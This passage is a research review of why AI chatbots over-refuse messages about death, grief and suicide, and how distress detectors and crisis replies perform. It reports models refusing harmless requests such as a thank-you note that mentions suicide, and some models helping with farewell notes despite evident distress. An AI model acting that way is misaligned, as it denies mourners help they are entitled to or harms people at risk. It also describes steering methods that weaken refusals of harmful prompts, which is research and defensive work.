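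All of this evidence comes from English prompts and models with at most 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested no closed models, such as Claude or GPT, and they switched off the Qwen models' reasoning step. Wording also affects how often models refuse harmful requests, so some of their current safety depends on the words in the prompt. Making a model less sensitive to a word can therefore reduce correct refusals as well as false ones.

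### Where words for death rank

The study does not establish that "dead" and "suicide" are near the top of this ranking. Among the ten highest-scoring words for Qwen3.5-4B, only "infanticide" names a kind of death. The paper's appendix gives ranks for a few words about weapons, hacking and drugs, but none for "dead", "widow", "grief" or "suicide". The full tables, which the researchers released, could supply the missing ranks for single words, but they have no row for a phrase such as "passed away".

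A word's score can change with the prompt it follows, so its rank in one table would not show how a model treats it in a message about a loss. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words when it followed prompts that the model already refused, but higher than only 70% when it followed ordinary requests. "Shoot" fell from the 91st percentile to the 25th. If words for death behave in the same way, "suicide" might have little effect in a plain request for a thank-you note and a much larger effect in a question that already sounds risky, such as the widow's question about the tablets.

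Models also rank words differently. The correlation between two models' tables ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 depending on the pair, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. Someone who learns to avoid a word with one chatbot may find that another chatbot reacts to a different word.

Rewording may also be impossible. In a related test, the drafting model found no equivalent for "self-harm" that lacked an association with harm. The same may well be true of "suicide". "He took his own life" sounds gentler to some people but still plainly refers to suicide, and a sister who wants to say how her brother died has few other ways to say it.

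### How training creates the habit

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates the direction they found. Kim and Kim studied which part of a refusal causes a model to learn to react to words during training.

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests with suitable replies. Many of these replies contain a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The refusal statement is the same whatever the user asked, so a model can learn to predict it from a word that often appears in harmful requests. In this form of word association, a word predicts a whole kind of reply.

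To test this, Kim and Kim trained four small models that had not yet learned to follow instructions on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They changed only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Higher figures are better on XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless requests that look harmful, and lower figures are better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests.

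| Form of the training replies | XSTest answered (%) | OKTest answered (%) | AdvBench answered (%) | MaliciousInstruct answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal statement alone | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
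| Rationale alone | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with refusal statements apologised and said it couldn't provide information that might cause harm. The model trained on rationales alone gave instructions. When a request was actually harmful, that model usually explained the danger without giving any help.

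The most surprising result came from putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The phrase is not a refusal, yet a model shown it with the rationales answered far fewer harmless requests than a model shown the rationales alone. The problem therefore comes partly from repeating any fixed opening after harmful requests. Varying the refusal statement helped, which fits this explanation, but less than leaving it out.

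Kim and Kim tied the effect to particular words in a further experiment using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained a separate model for each word, adding the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose request contained it. The other replies had only a rationale. They then asked every model 50 harmless questions about each word. The table shows the percentage each model answered.

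| Word with refusal statements in training | Drug questions | Kill questions | Money questions | Steal questions | Shoot questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Drug | **70** | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| Kill | 80 | **76** | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| Money | 86 | 80 | **36** | 64 | 88 |
| Steal | 86 | 84 | 42 | **52** | 90 |
| Shoot | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | **72** |

In every column, the model given refusal statements containing that column's word has the lowest figure. If the choice of word made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 3,125 times (1/5 for each of the five columns, multiplied together).

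The effects are less impressive in size. For "kill", the fall from 82% to 76% is three questions out of 50. The "money" column fell to 42% even in models that had seen refusal statements with some other word, so only 6 points of its 24-point fall seem specific to "money". A refusal statement therefore makes a model somewhat more cautious about the word it contains, and sometimes about other words too.

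Nobody has run this experiment with "suicide" or "dead". If many requests about suicide in a developer's training data all received the same stock refusal, the model would probably develop a similar habit, and the request for a thank-you note might trigger it. The habit may be much weaker in commercial products, because companies use far more training data than Kim and Kim did and can include harmless requests that contain the same words.

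### Reasons and reflection

Training on rationales slightly increased the share of harmful requests that models answered on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Rationales that named the requested act reduced false refusals further, but Mistral then answered 8% of the harmful requests. On four other tests, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both refusal statements and rationales. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

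A developer can get part of the benefit without training the model. Kim and Kim placed five sample exchanges in the prompt, two of them about harmful requests. When those two contained only rationales, Llama answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 52% when they also contained refusal statements.

Si and colleagues had models reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse it, first by prompting existing chat models to do so. With this prompt, Gemma-7B answered 68% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 52%, and Llama-3-8B answered 94%, up from 86%. Neither model answered more than 2% of the harmful ones, with or without the reasoning prompt.

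Si and colleagues then trained 15 models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. In one version of the data, the reply to each harmful request was a standard refusal. In the other, a short reflection on the request came before the refusal. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained without the reflections and 96% when trained with reflections written by GPT-4. Reflections that the models wrote themselves helped less. Si and colleagues report safety results for four of the models. The share of harmful MaliciousInstruct requests that these models answered changed by no more than 4 points in either direction.

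Si and colleagues kept the standard refusal that Kim and Kim blame for the problem, but they put it after the reasoning, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the Llama results above, moving the refusal statement from the beginning to the end raised the share of answered XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%. A model that has to describe the request before it can refuse has to use more of the sentence. For the thank-you note, it would have to write something about flowers and colleagues before deciding.

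Reflection makes a reply longer and slower, which matters little for a condolence letter. It also can't supply missing facts, such as whether the man in "I just want to be with him" is dead or in hospital.

### Adjusting a model's internal activity

Developers can also reduce refusals without retraining the model, by shifting its internal state away from refusal each time it answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, which refused 88.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. A small adjustment lowered this rate by 2.9 percentage points, and the largest lowered it by 21.5. The model followed instructions and solved maths problems about as well as before.

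The largest adjustment also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 4.1 points, from 98.6%. The small adjustment reduced them by only 0.6 points, but the researchers could not rule out that the harmfulness of the model's answers rose by slightly more than the 2-point limit they had set in advance.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including over-refusal. Adjusting a model along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so targeting the over-refusal direction had little advantage. In that respect, the method resembles moving a classifier's threshold.

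Kim and Kim compared such adjustments with changes to the training data by applying SCANS, a method that adjusts internal activity, to their Llama models. In the model trained on replies that began with a refusal statement, SCANS raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 52%. The model trained on rationales alone answered 71% without SCANS and 74% with it. At least in this small model, changing the training replies reduced false refusals more than adjusting the model afterwards.

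### What companies report about current models

Companies describe false refusals as rare in their recent models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. It also reported that some of the models' responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had worsened. New standing instructions for the Claude app largely corrected this. A model can thus readily answer harmless questions about suicide and still respond badly to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts.

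Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports "low unjustified refusals" but gives its scores as changes from the previous model, so they don't show how often the model refuses. All three companies have since released newer models, so none of these statements describes the newest products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announced successors in November.

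These statements also give no refusal rate for messages about death, suicide or self-harm, which could be high even if the overall rate is low. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 10,000 harmless test prompts, or 0.2%. If 50 of the prompts were about suicide and all 20 refusals were among them, the model would be refusing 40% of the harmless prompts about suicide. Readers could check for this if companies published their rates by topic.

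Tests of the model alone also miss errors by the safety systems around it. Fable 5 has a separate biology safeguard that hands some questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update reduced these switches by about 85% in testing, and users should see far fewer of them on everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. A widow who wanted to understand her husband's last blood tests could have received her answer from the less capable model. That is much better than a refusal, but the safeguard had nothing to do with her reason for asking.

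## Telling grief from suicidal intent

A chatbot that agrees to write a thank-you note after a suicide still has to judge from the user's words whether that person is at risk. This task, called distress detection, is especially hard with bereaved people because grief and suicidal intent share much of their vocabulary.

A widow may write that she can't go on like this, that she wants the pain to stop and that she would give anything to see her husband again. Someone planning suicide may write the same things, and both may mention death, goodbyes and sleepless nights. Because these words appear in both kinds of text, a model that learns from co-occurrence can't distinguish grief from suicidal intent by the words alone.

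*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) gives bereavement as an example of an event that can push someone towards suicide faster than any scheduled check-up would detect. A death in the family is therefore weak evidence of risk, but a clinician would still want to know about it, and a detector that ignored every mention of a loss would discard useful information.

### What a single word leaves out

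Krishnan and colleagues, one of whom is a psychiatrist, write that clinicians consider whether the writer means themselves or someone else, whether a wish to die is passive or active, whether the person has a plan or the means to carry it out, and how urgent the situation is. It also matters whether an event is past or present, and whether the writer is using a figure of speech. The table applies these distinctions to invented sentences.

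| Sentence | Word a simple list would catch | What the word does not show |
|---|---|---|
| "I lost my brother to suicide." | suicide | Someone else died, and the death is in the past |
| "These probate forms are killing me." | killing | The writer is exaggerating |
| "I tried to kill myself after the funeral." | kill | The attempt is in the past, but it was the writer's own |
| "Some mornings I'm sorry I woke up." | none | The writer has a passive wish to be dead |
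| "I've written the letters and chosen the day." | none | The writer may have a plan |
| "I want to be with her again." | none | The sentence could express longing or intent |

"I lost my brother to suicide" contains "suicide", the most alarming word in the table, but gives no sign that the writer is in danger. The rest of the message could change that. "I lost my brother to suicide, and lately I understand why he did it" is still about someone else's death, but a friend who received it would be right to ask how the writer was doing.

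The past tense is reassuring only when the sentence is about another person. Krishnan and colleagues use a scale that puts a recent attempt by the writer at the most severe level. "I died with him that day" is a figure of speech, like the complaint about probate forms, but it may describe real despair, so a detector that dismissed every metaphor as harmless would make mistakes.

A passive wish to die needs a different response from an intention to act. Krishnan and colleagues contrast "I wish I wasn't here" with a message from someone who has the means and has picked a night. The first calls for a conversation and a plan for staying safe, while the second may call for emergency help.

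"I want to be with her again" has at least three plausible meanings. The writer may miss her, may expect to meet her in an afterlife many years from now, or may want to die. Neither a psychiatrist nor a model could reliably tell which is meant without more context. The religious meaning is likely if the writer adds "and I believe I will be, when my time comes", but "and I've picked the day" makes it an emergency.

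### Grading posts as a psychiatrist would

Krishnan and colleagues tested how well automated systems make these distinctions. In May 2026 they collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts. The team's psychiatrist, Jungjin Kim, graded every post on a four-level scale based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument.

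The researchers then compared Kim's grades with those of several systems. One was OpenAI's moderation service. Its self-harm scores are not clinical levels, so the researchers converted them into levels using cut-offs they set by hand. They also gave general-purpose language models a prompt in which Kim defined the four levels and explained how they differ.

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a system could do fairly well by guessing the commonest level. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each level:

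- Precision = posts correctly given the level / all posts given the level
- Recall = posts correctly given the level / all posts that belong at the level
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the four scores, so the smallest level counts as much as the largest. The table compares the better of two versions of the moderation service with Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the prompted models. The two figures marked "about" were calculated from the averages.

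| Level | What the post shows | Posts | Moderation service, F1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide, with no clear sign that the writer is at risk | 127 | 0.415 | 0.786 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a passive wish to die, without a plan | 54 | 0.175 | about 0.32 |
| Behavior | Active thoughts of suicide, with signs such as urgency or access to means | 123 | about 0.28 | 0.467 |
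| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | 212 | 0.712 | 0.676 |
| **Macro F1** | | 516 | **0.395** | **0.562** |

The moderation service often rated posts too severely. It labelled 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt, the most severe level. So more than a third of the people who had expressed hopelessness or a passive wish to die would have looked like emergencies. The service did much better at the simpler task of separating the two lower levels from the two upper ones, with an F1 of 0.860, slightly above Haiku's 0.836.

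The Indicator level matters most for bereaved users, because "I lost my brother to suicide" would belong there. The moderation service did far worse than Haiku at this level. But the level also includes posts that comfort others or share sources of help, and the study gives no separate results for bereaved writers.

Neither a larger model nor more reasoning helped on these posts. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Haiku, had a macro F1 of 0.520. Asking Haiku to reason before it answered lowered its score to 0.435. Si and colleagues found that reflection reduces false refusals, but that is a different task. The length of the text may also matter, since reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5% on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician.

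That second set included 180 happy, neutral, sad or angry sentences that did not refer to suicide. On these cleaner texts, the moderation service's F1 for separating lower from higher risk fell to 0.40–0.43 because it rated many lower-risk sentences too severely. The sad sentences are the closest the study comes to ordinary mourning. The researchers left out another 45 sentences that the clinician had written to be impossible to classify without context, a group that could have included "I want to be with her again."

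Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their comparison. Kim wrote the scale's definitions, graded the posts and wrote the prompt that did so well, so a model that follows his prompt has an advantage in matching his judgement. He did finish the definitions and the prompt before he graded anything. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level, but only Kim graded the other 496. He also had only the text, without an interview or any information about what happened to the writer.

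All the Reddit posts came from a crisis forum, so the main test contained no ordinary text and cannot measure how often the moderation service would flag a message about probate or a funeral. The service was also built to flag content, not to grade clinical risk, and better cut-off points might have improved its score. The study gives good reason not to use such scores to measure severity, but weaker evidence that a clinical prompt made the difference, because the two systems differed in much more than their instructions.

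### A detector that suspects every loss

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector that shows the effect of trying to miss nobody at risk. The system first ran each post through a small classifier based on BERT, then sent posts that were long or hard to classify to a second stage. In one version, the second stage took votes from three "agents", which were the same language model given different prompts. One prompt asked for balance, one for caution about raising an alarm, and one for extreme sensitivity.

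The prompt for the over-sensitive agent lists "Recent losses" as a clue to suicidal intent, along with isolation and chronic pain. It instructs the model to choose "suicide" when in doubt, and to count even an offer to support other people, a question about the meaning of life, or nervousness about asking someone out as a clue. A widow's message such as "My husband died last month and I'm not sleeping" would match several of these clues.

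Song and colleagues tested the agents on Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, a general forum for young people. They also used DeepSuiMind, a collection of 1,605 model-written posts that express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Detector | Reddit posts from the suicide forum caught (%) | Indirect posts caught (%) | Posts from r/teenagers wrongly flagged (%) |
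|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 96.7 | 88.5 | about 2 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8 | 51.7 | about 14 |
| GPT-5, over-sensitive prompt | 99.98 | 99.0 | about 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced prompt | 90.5 | 94.0 | about 6 |
| Two stages with votes from the agents | 98.7 | 99.9 | about 4 |

The over-sensitive agent caught almost all the suicidal posts because it flagged nearly every post. Its precision on the Reddit posts was only about 55%, barely better than calling every post suicidal. The finished system avoided most of these false alarms because no single agent could decide the result. However, the harmless posts came from teenagers writing about everyday life, so the test does not show how any of these detectors would handle messages from mourners. The share of messages wrongly flagged would probably be higher for mourners, since they write about death far more often.

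Song and colleagues also built a version that used a checklist. A language model answered set questions about each post, such as whether it expressed suicidal intent, mentioned a plan, method or timing, used metaphorical language, or contained a farewell. Other programs then classified the post from the answers.

The checklist covers some of the distinctions that can't be made from single words, but it doesn't ask who the post is about. Suppose a woman writes how and when her brother killed himself, and adds that the family said goodbye to him on Friday. Someone reading the checklist literally would have to answer yes to its questions about method, timing and farewell. The model might answer more sensibly than the wording requires, but it would do so without help from the checklist.

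### Danger without a dangerous word

A detector this sensitive is useful for catching indirect posts like "The world would be better off without me" and "I won't be a burden much longer", which contain no word for death. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt missed nearly half of the posts in DeepSuiMind. That prompt told it to treat signs of coping or support as evidence against suicide, which may explain some of the misses. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 94% with the same prompt.

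These figures may not apply to messages people write. Language models produced every post in DeepSuiMind, and the euphemisms in those posts may be more uniform than those of people in distress. Every post was also meant to express suicidal thoughts, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

Euphemisms are harder still to interpret in grief, because mourners already use them for the person who died. If a man has written that his wife is "at peace" and "gone on ahead", "I'll be at peace soon too" could express suicidal intent, or it could mean that he expects to feel calmer after the funeral. A detector will find the first meaning if it has learned to treat "at peace" as "dead", and miss it otherwise.

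Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a related test by Mpathic, a Seattle company. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, for six major models. The chatbots mostly avoided giving dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

Models can also miss warning signs when a user asks for a farewell note. In August, Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Recent models encouraged suicide much less often than earlier ones, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

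A blanket refusal to write farewells would hurt mourners. "Help me write a goodbye letter to my wife" could come from a man who wants to read the letter at her grave. If she is alive, he may be leaving the marriage or planning suicide. The word "goodbye" fits all three cases, so the right response depends on whether the letter is about her death or his own plans to leave or die.

A detector that understood every euphemism would still miss people who keep their suicidal thoughts out of their writing. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Katie Busch and colleagues of patients who died by suicide, 78% of whom, in their last conversation on the subject, had denied having suicidal thoughts.

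### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 15 in 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 13.5 | about 100 | about 113 |
| **No alarm** | 1.5 | about 9,885 | about 9,887 |
| **Total** | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

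(0.0015 × 0.90) / (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

About one alarm in eight would be for someone at risk. The detector wrongly flags only one in a hundred users who are not at risk, but there are 666 of them for each user who is.

This effect also makes systems look more accurate on balanced test collections than they would be in practice. Song and colleagues' finished system flagged about 4% of the harmless posts in a collection where half the posts were suicidal, so about 96% of its alarms were correct. If it made errors at the same rates among 10,000 users with 15 at risk, it would raise about 15 true alarms and 360 false ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. The over-sensitive agent alone would flag more than 8,000 people to find the same 15.

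The 15 in 10,000 matches a real estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues put this at more than 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those users would raise about 8 million false alarms a week.

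The match is only approximate because OpenAI counted what people wrote, not who was at risk. Some people at risk never mention it, and some explicit statements may come from people who are testing the chatbot or writing fiction. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can considerably change figures this rare. The detector in the example would flag 113 people in 10,000, so treating every flag as correct would overestimate the true number more than sevenfold. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own detection, but it acknowledges that useful recall requires some false positives and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

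OpenAI's second figure, 0.05% of messages, is consistent with the first because it counts messages rather than users. A user who writes one explicit message during the week counts once in the first figure, however many harmless messages that person also sends. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent.

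Suppose 10,000 users each send 50 messages a week, or 500,000 in total. Then 0.15% of users is 15 people, and 0.05% of messages is 250. The two percentages do not show whether those messages come mostly from the 15 people or are spread among many others who had expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The choice of unit also affects the number of false alarms. A detector that checks each message separately has many chances to make a mistake about the same person. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sends 50 of them has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm:

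1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across users, though. A detector that reacts to "dead" will repeatedly flag someone arranging a funeral. As with refusals, a low average can hide a high rate for one group. If 20 of the roughly 100 false alarms in the example concerned a group of 100 bereaved users who were all safe, the false alarm rate for that group would be 20%. None of the studies described here measured the rate for bereaved people.

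### Recognising distress and answering it well

Detection is only useful if a good response follows. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight models responded to 3,247 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, drawn from three collections. Some prompts included labels that described the post, such as "self-harm" or themes like loneliness and feeling like a burden. Some included a protocol, developed with clinicians, for responding to such posts. Others included both or neither.

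A separate model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply refused to engage. It also checked each reply for 29 faults, including inattention to what the person had disclosed, stigma and false information. Goel and colleagues call a reply risky if it had at least one of these faults.

A few models accounted for most refusals. Without labels or the protocol, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 9% to 19%, depending on the collection. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7% of the time, and the other five models very rarely did. Risky replies were much more widespread. On the posts from r/SuicideWatch, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault, and inattention was a main cause. So a model can answer politely and at length without responding to what the person disclosed.

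| | No protocol | Clinicians' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **No labels** | 18% to 64% of replies to r/SuicideWatch posts were risky | Risk fell in 22 of 24 comparisons across all three collections |
| **Labels** | On r/SuicideWatch posts, risk rose for four of the eight models and fell for none | Risk fell in all 24 comparisons, to between 2% and 3% on r/SuicideWatch posts |

Telling the cautious models what a post was about made them refuse less often but did not make their replies safer. With these labels, Llama's refusals of r/SuicideWatch posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B's replies to posts from X (formerly Twitter) became more attentive, but the share containing inaccurate information, such as unsuitable sources of help, rose from 14% to 63%.

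Goel and colleagues also suppressed refusals directly in Phi-4-mini and Llama by removing the models' internal direction towards refusal, the kind of pattern that Zhang and colleagues studied. They tested this on sets with unusually many refused posts. Refusals became much rarer, but the share of risky replies rose in five of six comparisons. For Phi-4-mini on the r/SuicideWatch posts, it rose from 45% to 71%, and the share of replies that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 50% to 38%.

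The clinicians' protocol generally reduced refusals and risky replies. It told models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and point to support. To test whether it worked only by preventing refusals, the researchers kept it in place while making Phi-4-mini more likely to refuse. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky. The protocol had therefore improved the replies in other ways.

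These results come from an automated judge, not from people in distress, and a reply with none of the listed faults may still feel cold. The study also does not test false alarms. The protocol has a standard level for people who need sympathy but not a crisis response, which would suit many mourners. But the researchers treated every r/SuicideWatch post as a crisis when they gave models the labels for those posts. A widow might well be given the label "loneliness", and she would need a system that could choose the standard level.

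### Missed referrals

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to sources of help. The report appears to be based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The study tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and specified what a good reply in each conversation should contain.

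The researchers first selected the replies that met every requirement for recognising the crisis. They then calculated how often those replies missed at least one required step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service:

12,824 / 36,337 ≈ 35.3%

The best model missed a step in 15.9% of the conversations it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%. In a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Some models had given a helpline earlier in the conversation but left it out of the last reply, the only one the main test scored.

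The median model's replies met 82.5% of the requirements for recognising distress but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation with practical steps. They almost always avoided moralising. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first overall and wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words. Longer replies have more chances to meet a requirement, and adjusting for length moved the model to seventh.

Teenagers may face a similar problem. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, in which general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse. The 25% can't be compared with the 35.3%, because Rein and colleagues counted replies that missed any one of several specified steps.

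A filter can react more strongly to agitation than to suicidal intent. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Anger is common in grief, so such a system might not respond to a mourner who rages at a hospital, yet answer someone who calmly describes a suicide plan.

DistressBench classifies only 21 of its conversations as "Grief & Loss", too few for firm conclusions about bereavement. All of its conversations simulate people in crisis, so a model that gave everyone a crisis number would not score lower for it. The 35.3% figure is a reason to improve referrals for people in danger, but it doesn't justify giving a helpline number to everyone who mentions a death.

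### When the message describes ordinary grief

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can avoid treating ordinary grief as a disorder. The researchers asked 41 models for advice about 19 invented cases. As a control, they included a case that did not describe a disorder, in which a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier was in painful but uncomplicated grief. They wrote three versions of each case, as if a clinician, a family member or the person concerned were asking.

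The researchers checked whether models suggested complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that remains severe for a long time. They asked models either an open question about what they would recommend or a direct question about whether they would recommend any therapy. Models suggested the treatment in 27% of all replies but in only 6% of replies to the open question, so most of the suggestions followed the direct question.

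The 27% also overstates how readily the models recommended treatment for grief, because it includes conditional advice. Of the 246 replies that mentioned the therapy, 211 either said it was not needed now or recommended it only if the grief persisted. The other 35 are about 5% of all replies to the two questions. When 29 of the models rated treatments from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent), they gave this therapy an average of −0.03 as a first choice for the bereaved person.

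This is more reassuring than the BetterHelp study, in which models often treated everyday difficulties as symptoms. The models could apparently distinguish three weeks of mourning from an illness, at least when the message said how long ago the death was and described the person's state. But the audit covered treatment advice, not crisis detection, so it does not show how the models would have responded if the bereaved person had added, "I want to be with her again."

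## What a wrong word or a false positive does to a user

One widow who sees a helpline banner above a chatbot's reply may scroll past it and forget it within a minute. Another may close the app and not mention her husband's death to anyone for a week. Counts of refusals and false alarms don't measure this difference. Researchers have to ask people how an error affected them, and few have asked the bereaved.

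### Five kinds of harm

Errors with words for death can do harm in at least five ways. The examples in the table are invented, apart from the obituary.

| Harm | Definition | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt | An unfitting word or tone causes pain or anger | A phone suggests "That's great news" under a message about a death | Mourners have described jarring replies, but nobody has measured the pain |
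| Being treated as a danger or a patient | A system responds as if the user were a threat or needed treatment, when neither is true | A woman mentions her brother's suicide and gets only a crisis number | Simulations show it for mourners; real accounts come from people in crisis |
| Loss of help | A user gets less help than others who make the same kind of request | A chatbot refuses to write a thank-you note that mentions suicide | Tests of models show it, and some users have described it |
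| Withdrawal | A user stops disclosing something, to the system or to people | A man no longer tells his doctor how he is coping | Young people have described hiding self-injury from therapists; for chatbots it is only argued |
| Harm to the dead | An error damages a dead person's reputation or distorts how others remember them | An obituary calls a man "useless" | Such errors have appeared in public, but nobody has measured their effect |

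One error can have several of these effects. If a model refuses to help with a thank-you note that mentions a death, the refusal may hurt the user, leave the note unwritten and discourage the user from mentioning the death again. A user can also get worse help without noticing. ChatGPT, for example, has passed emotional messages to a different model, which may answer them less well.

### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

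*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults in the United States who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited respondents through the nonprofit Mental Health America in May and June 2025. Each respondent wrote about one memorable occasion, including what led to it, why they chose a chatbot and what they did afterwards. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians.

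The survey defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. In 40% of cases the trigger was a distressing event involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family argument. One respondent turned to ChatGPT after their father died, but bereavement is not a separate group in the results.

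Most respondents (79%) were satisfied with the experience. Afterwards, 60% took a step that research supports: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the next morning, when they could phone their therapist.

Another respondent grew more and more frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They did not call one, and went to sleep. Across the survey, 16% of respondents, or about eight people, went to sleep after their conversation, whether or not the chatbot had recommended a helpline. Ajmani and colleagues consider this less desirable than seeking support, but take it as a sign that any immediate danger had eased. Going to sleep is therefore weak evidence of harm.

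Nobody in the survey reported contacting a helpline, even when a chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. How much this means depends on how many people received such a recommendation. If a share p of them would normally call, the chance that none of n people calls is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If chatbots had referred all 53 respondents to a helpline and the true call rate were 5.5%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no calls. If they had referred only 10, the same would be true of a 26% call rate. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis. The result suggests that these users rarely acted on a referral, but it cannot show that referrals never work.

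*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from a larger survey of 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had experienced mental health problems in the past year. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that time. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of the participants, and most of those approved of the suggestion.

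These suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no link, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.86 includes both a useful benefit and a modest harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked to twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. But chatbots may suggest a friend mainly to users who have already mentioned one, so the suggestion may not have caused the contact.

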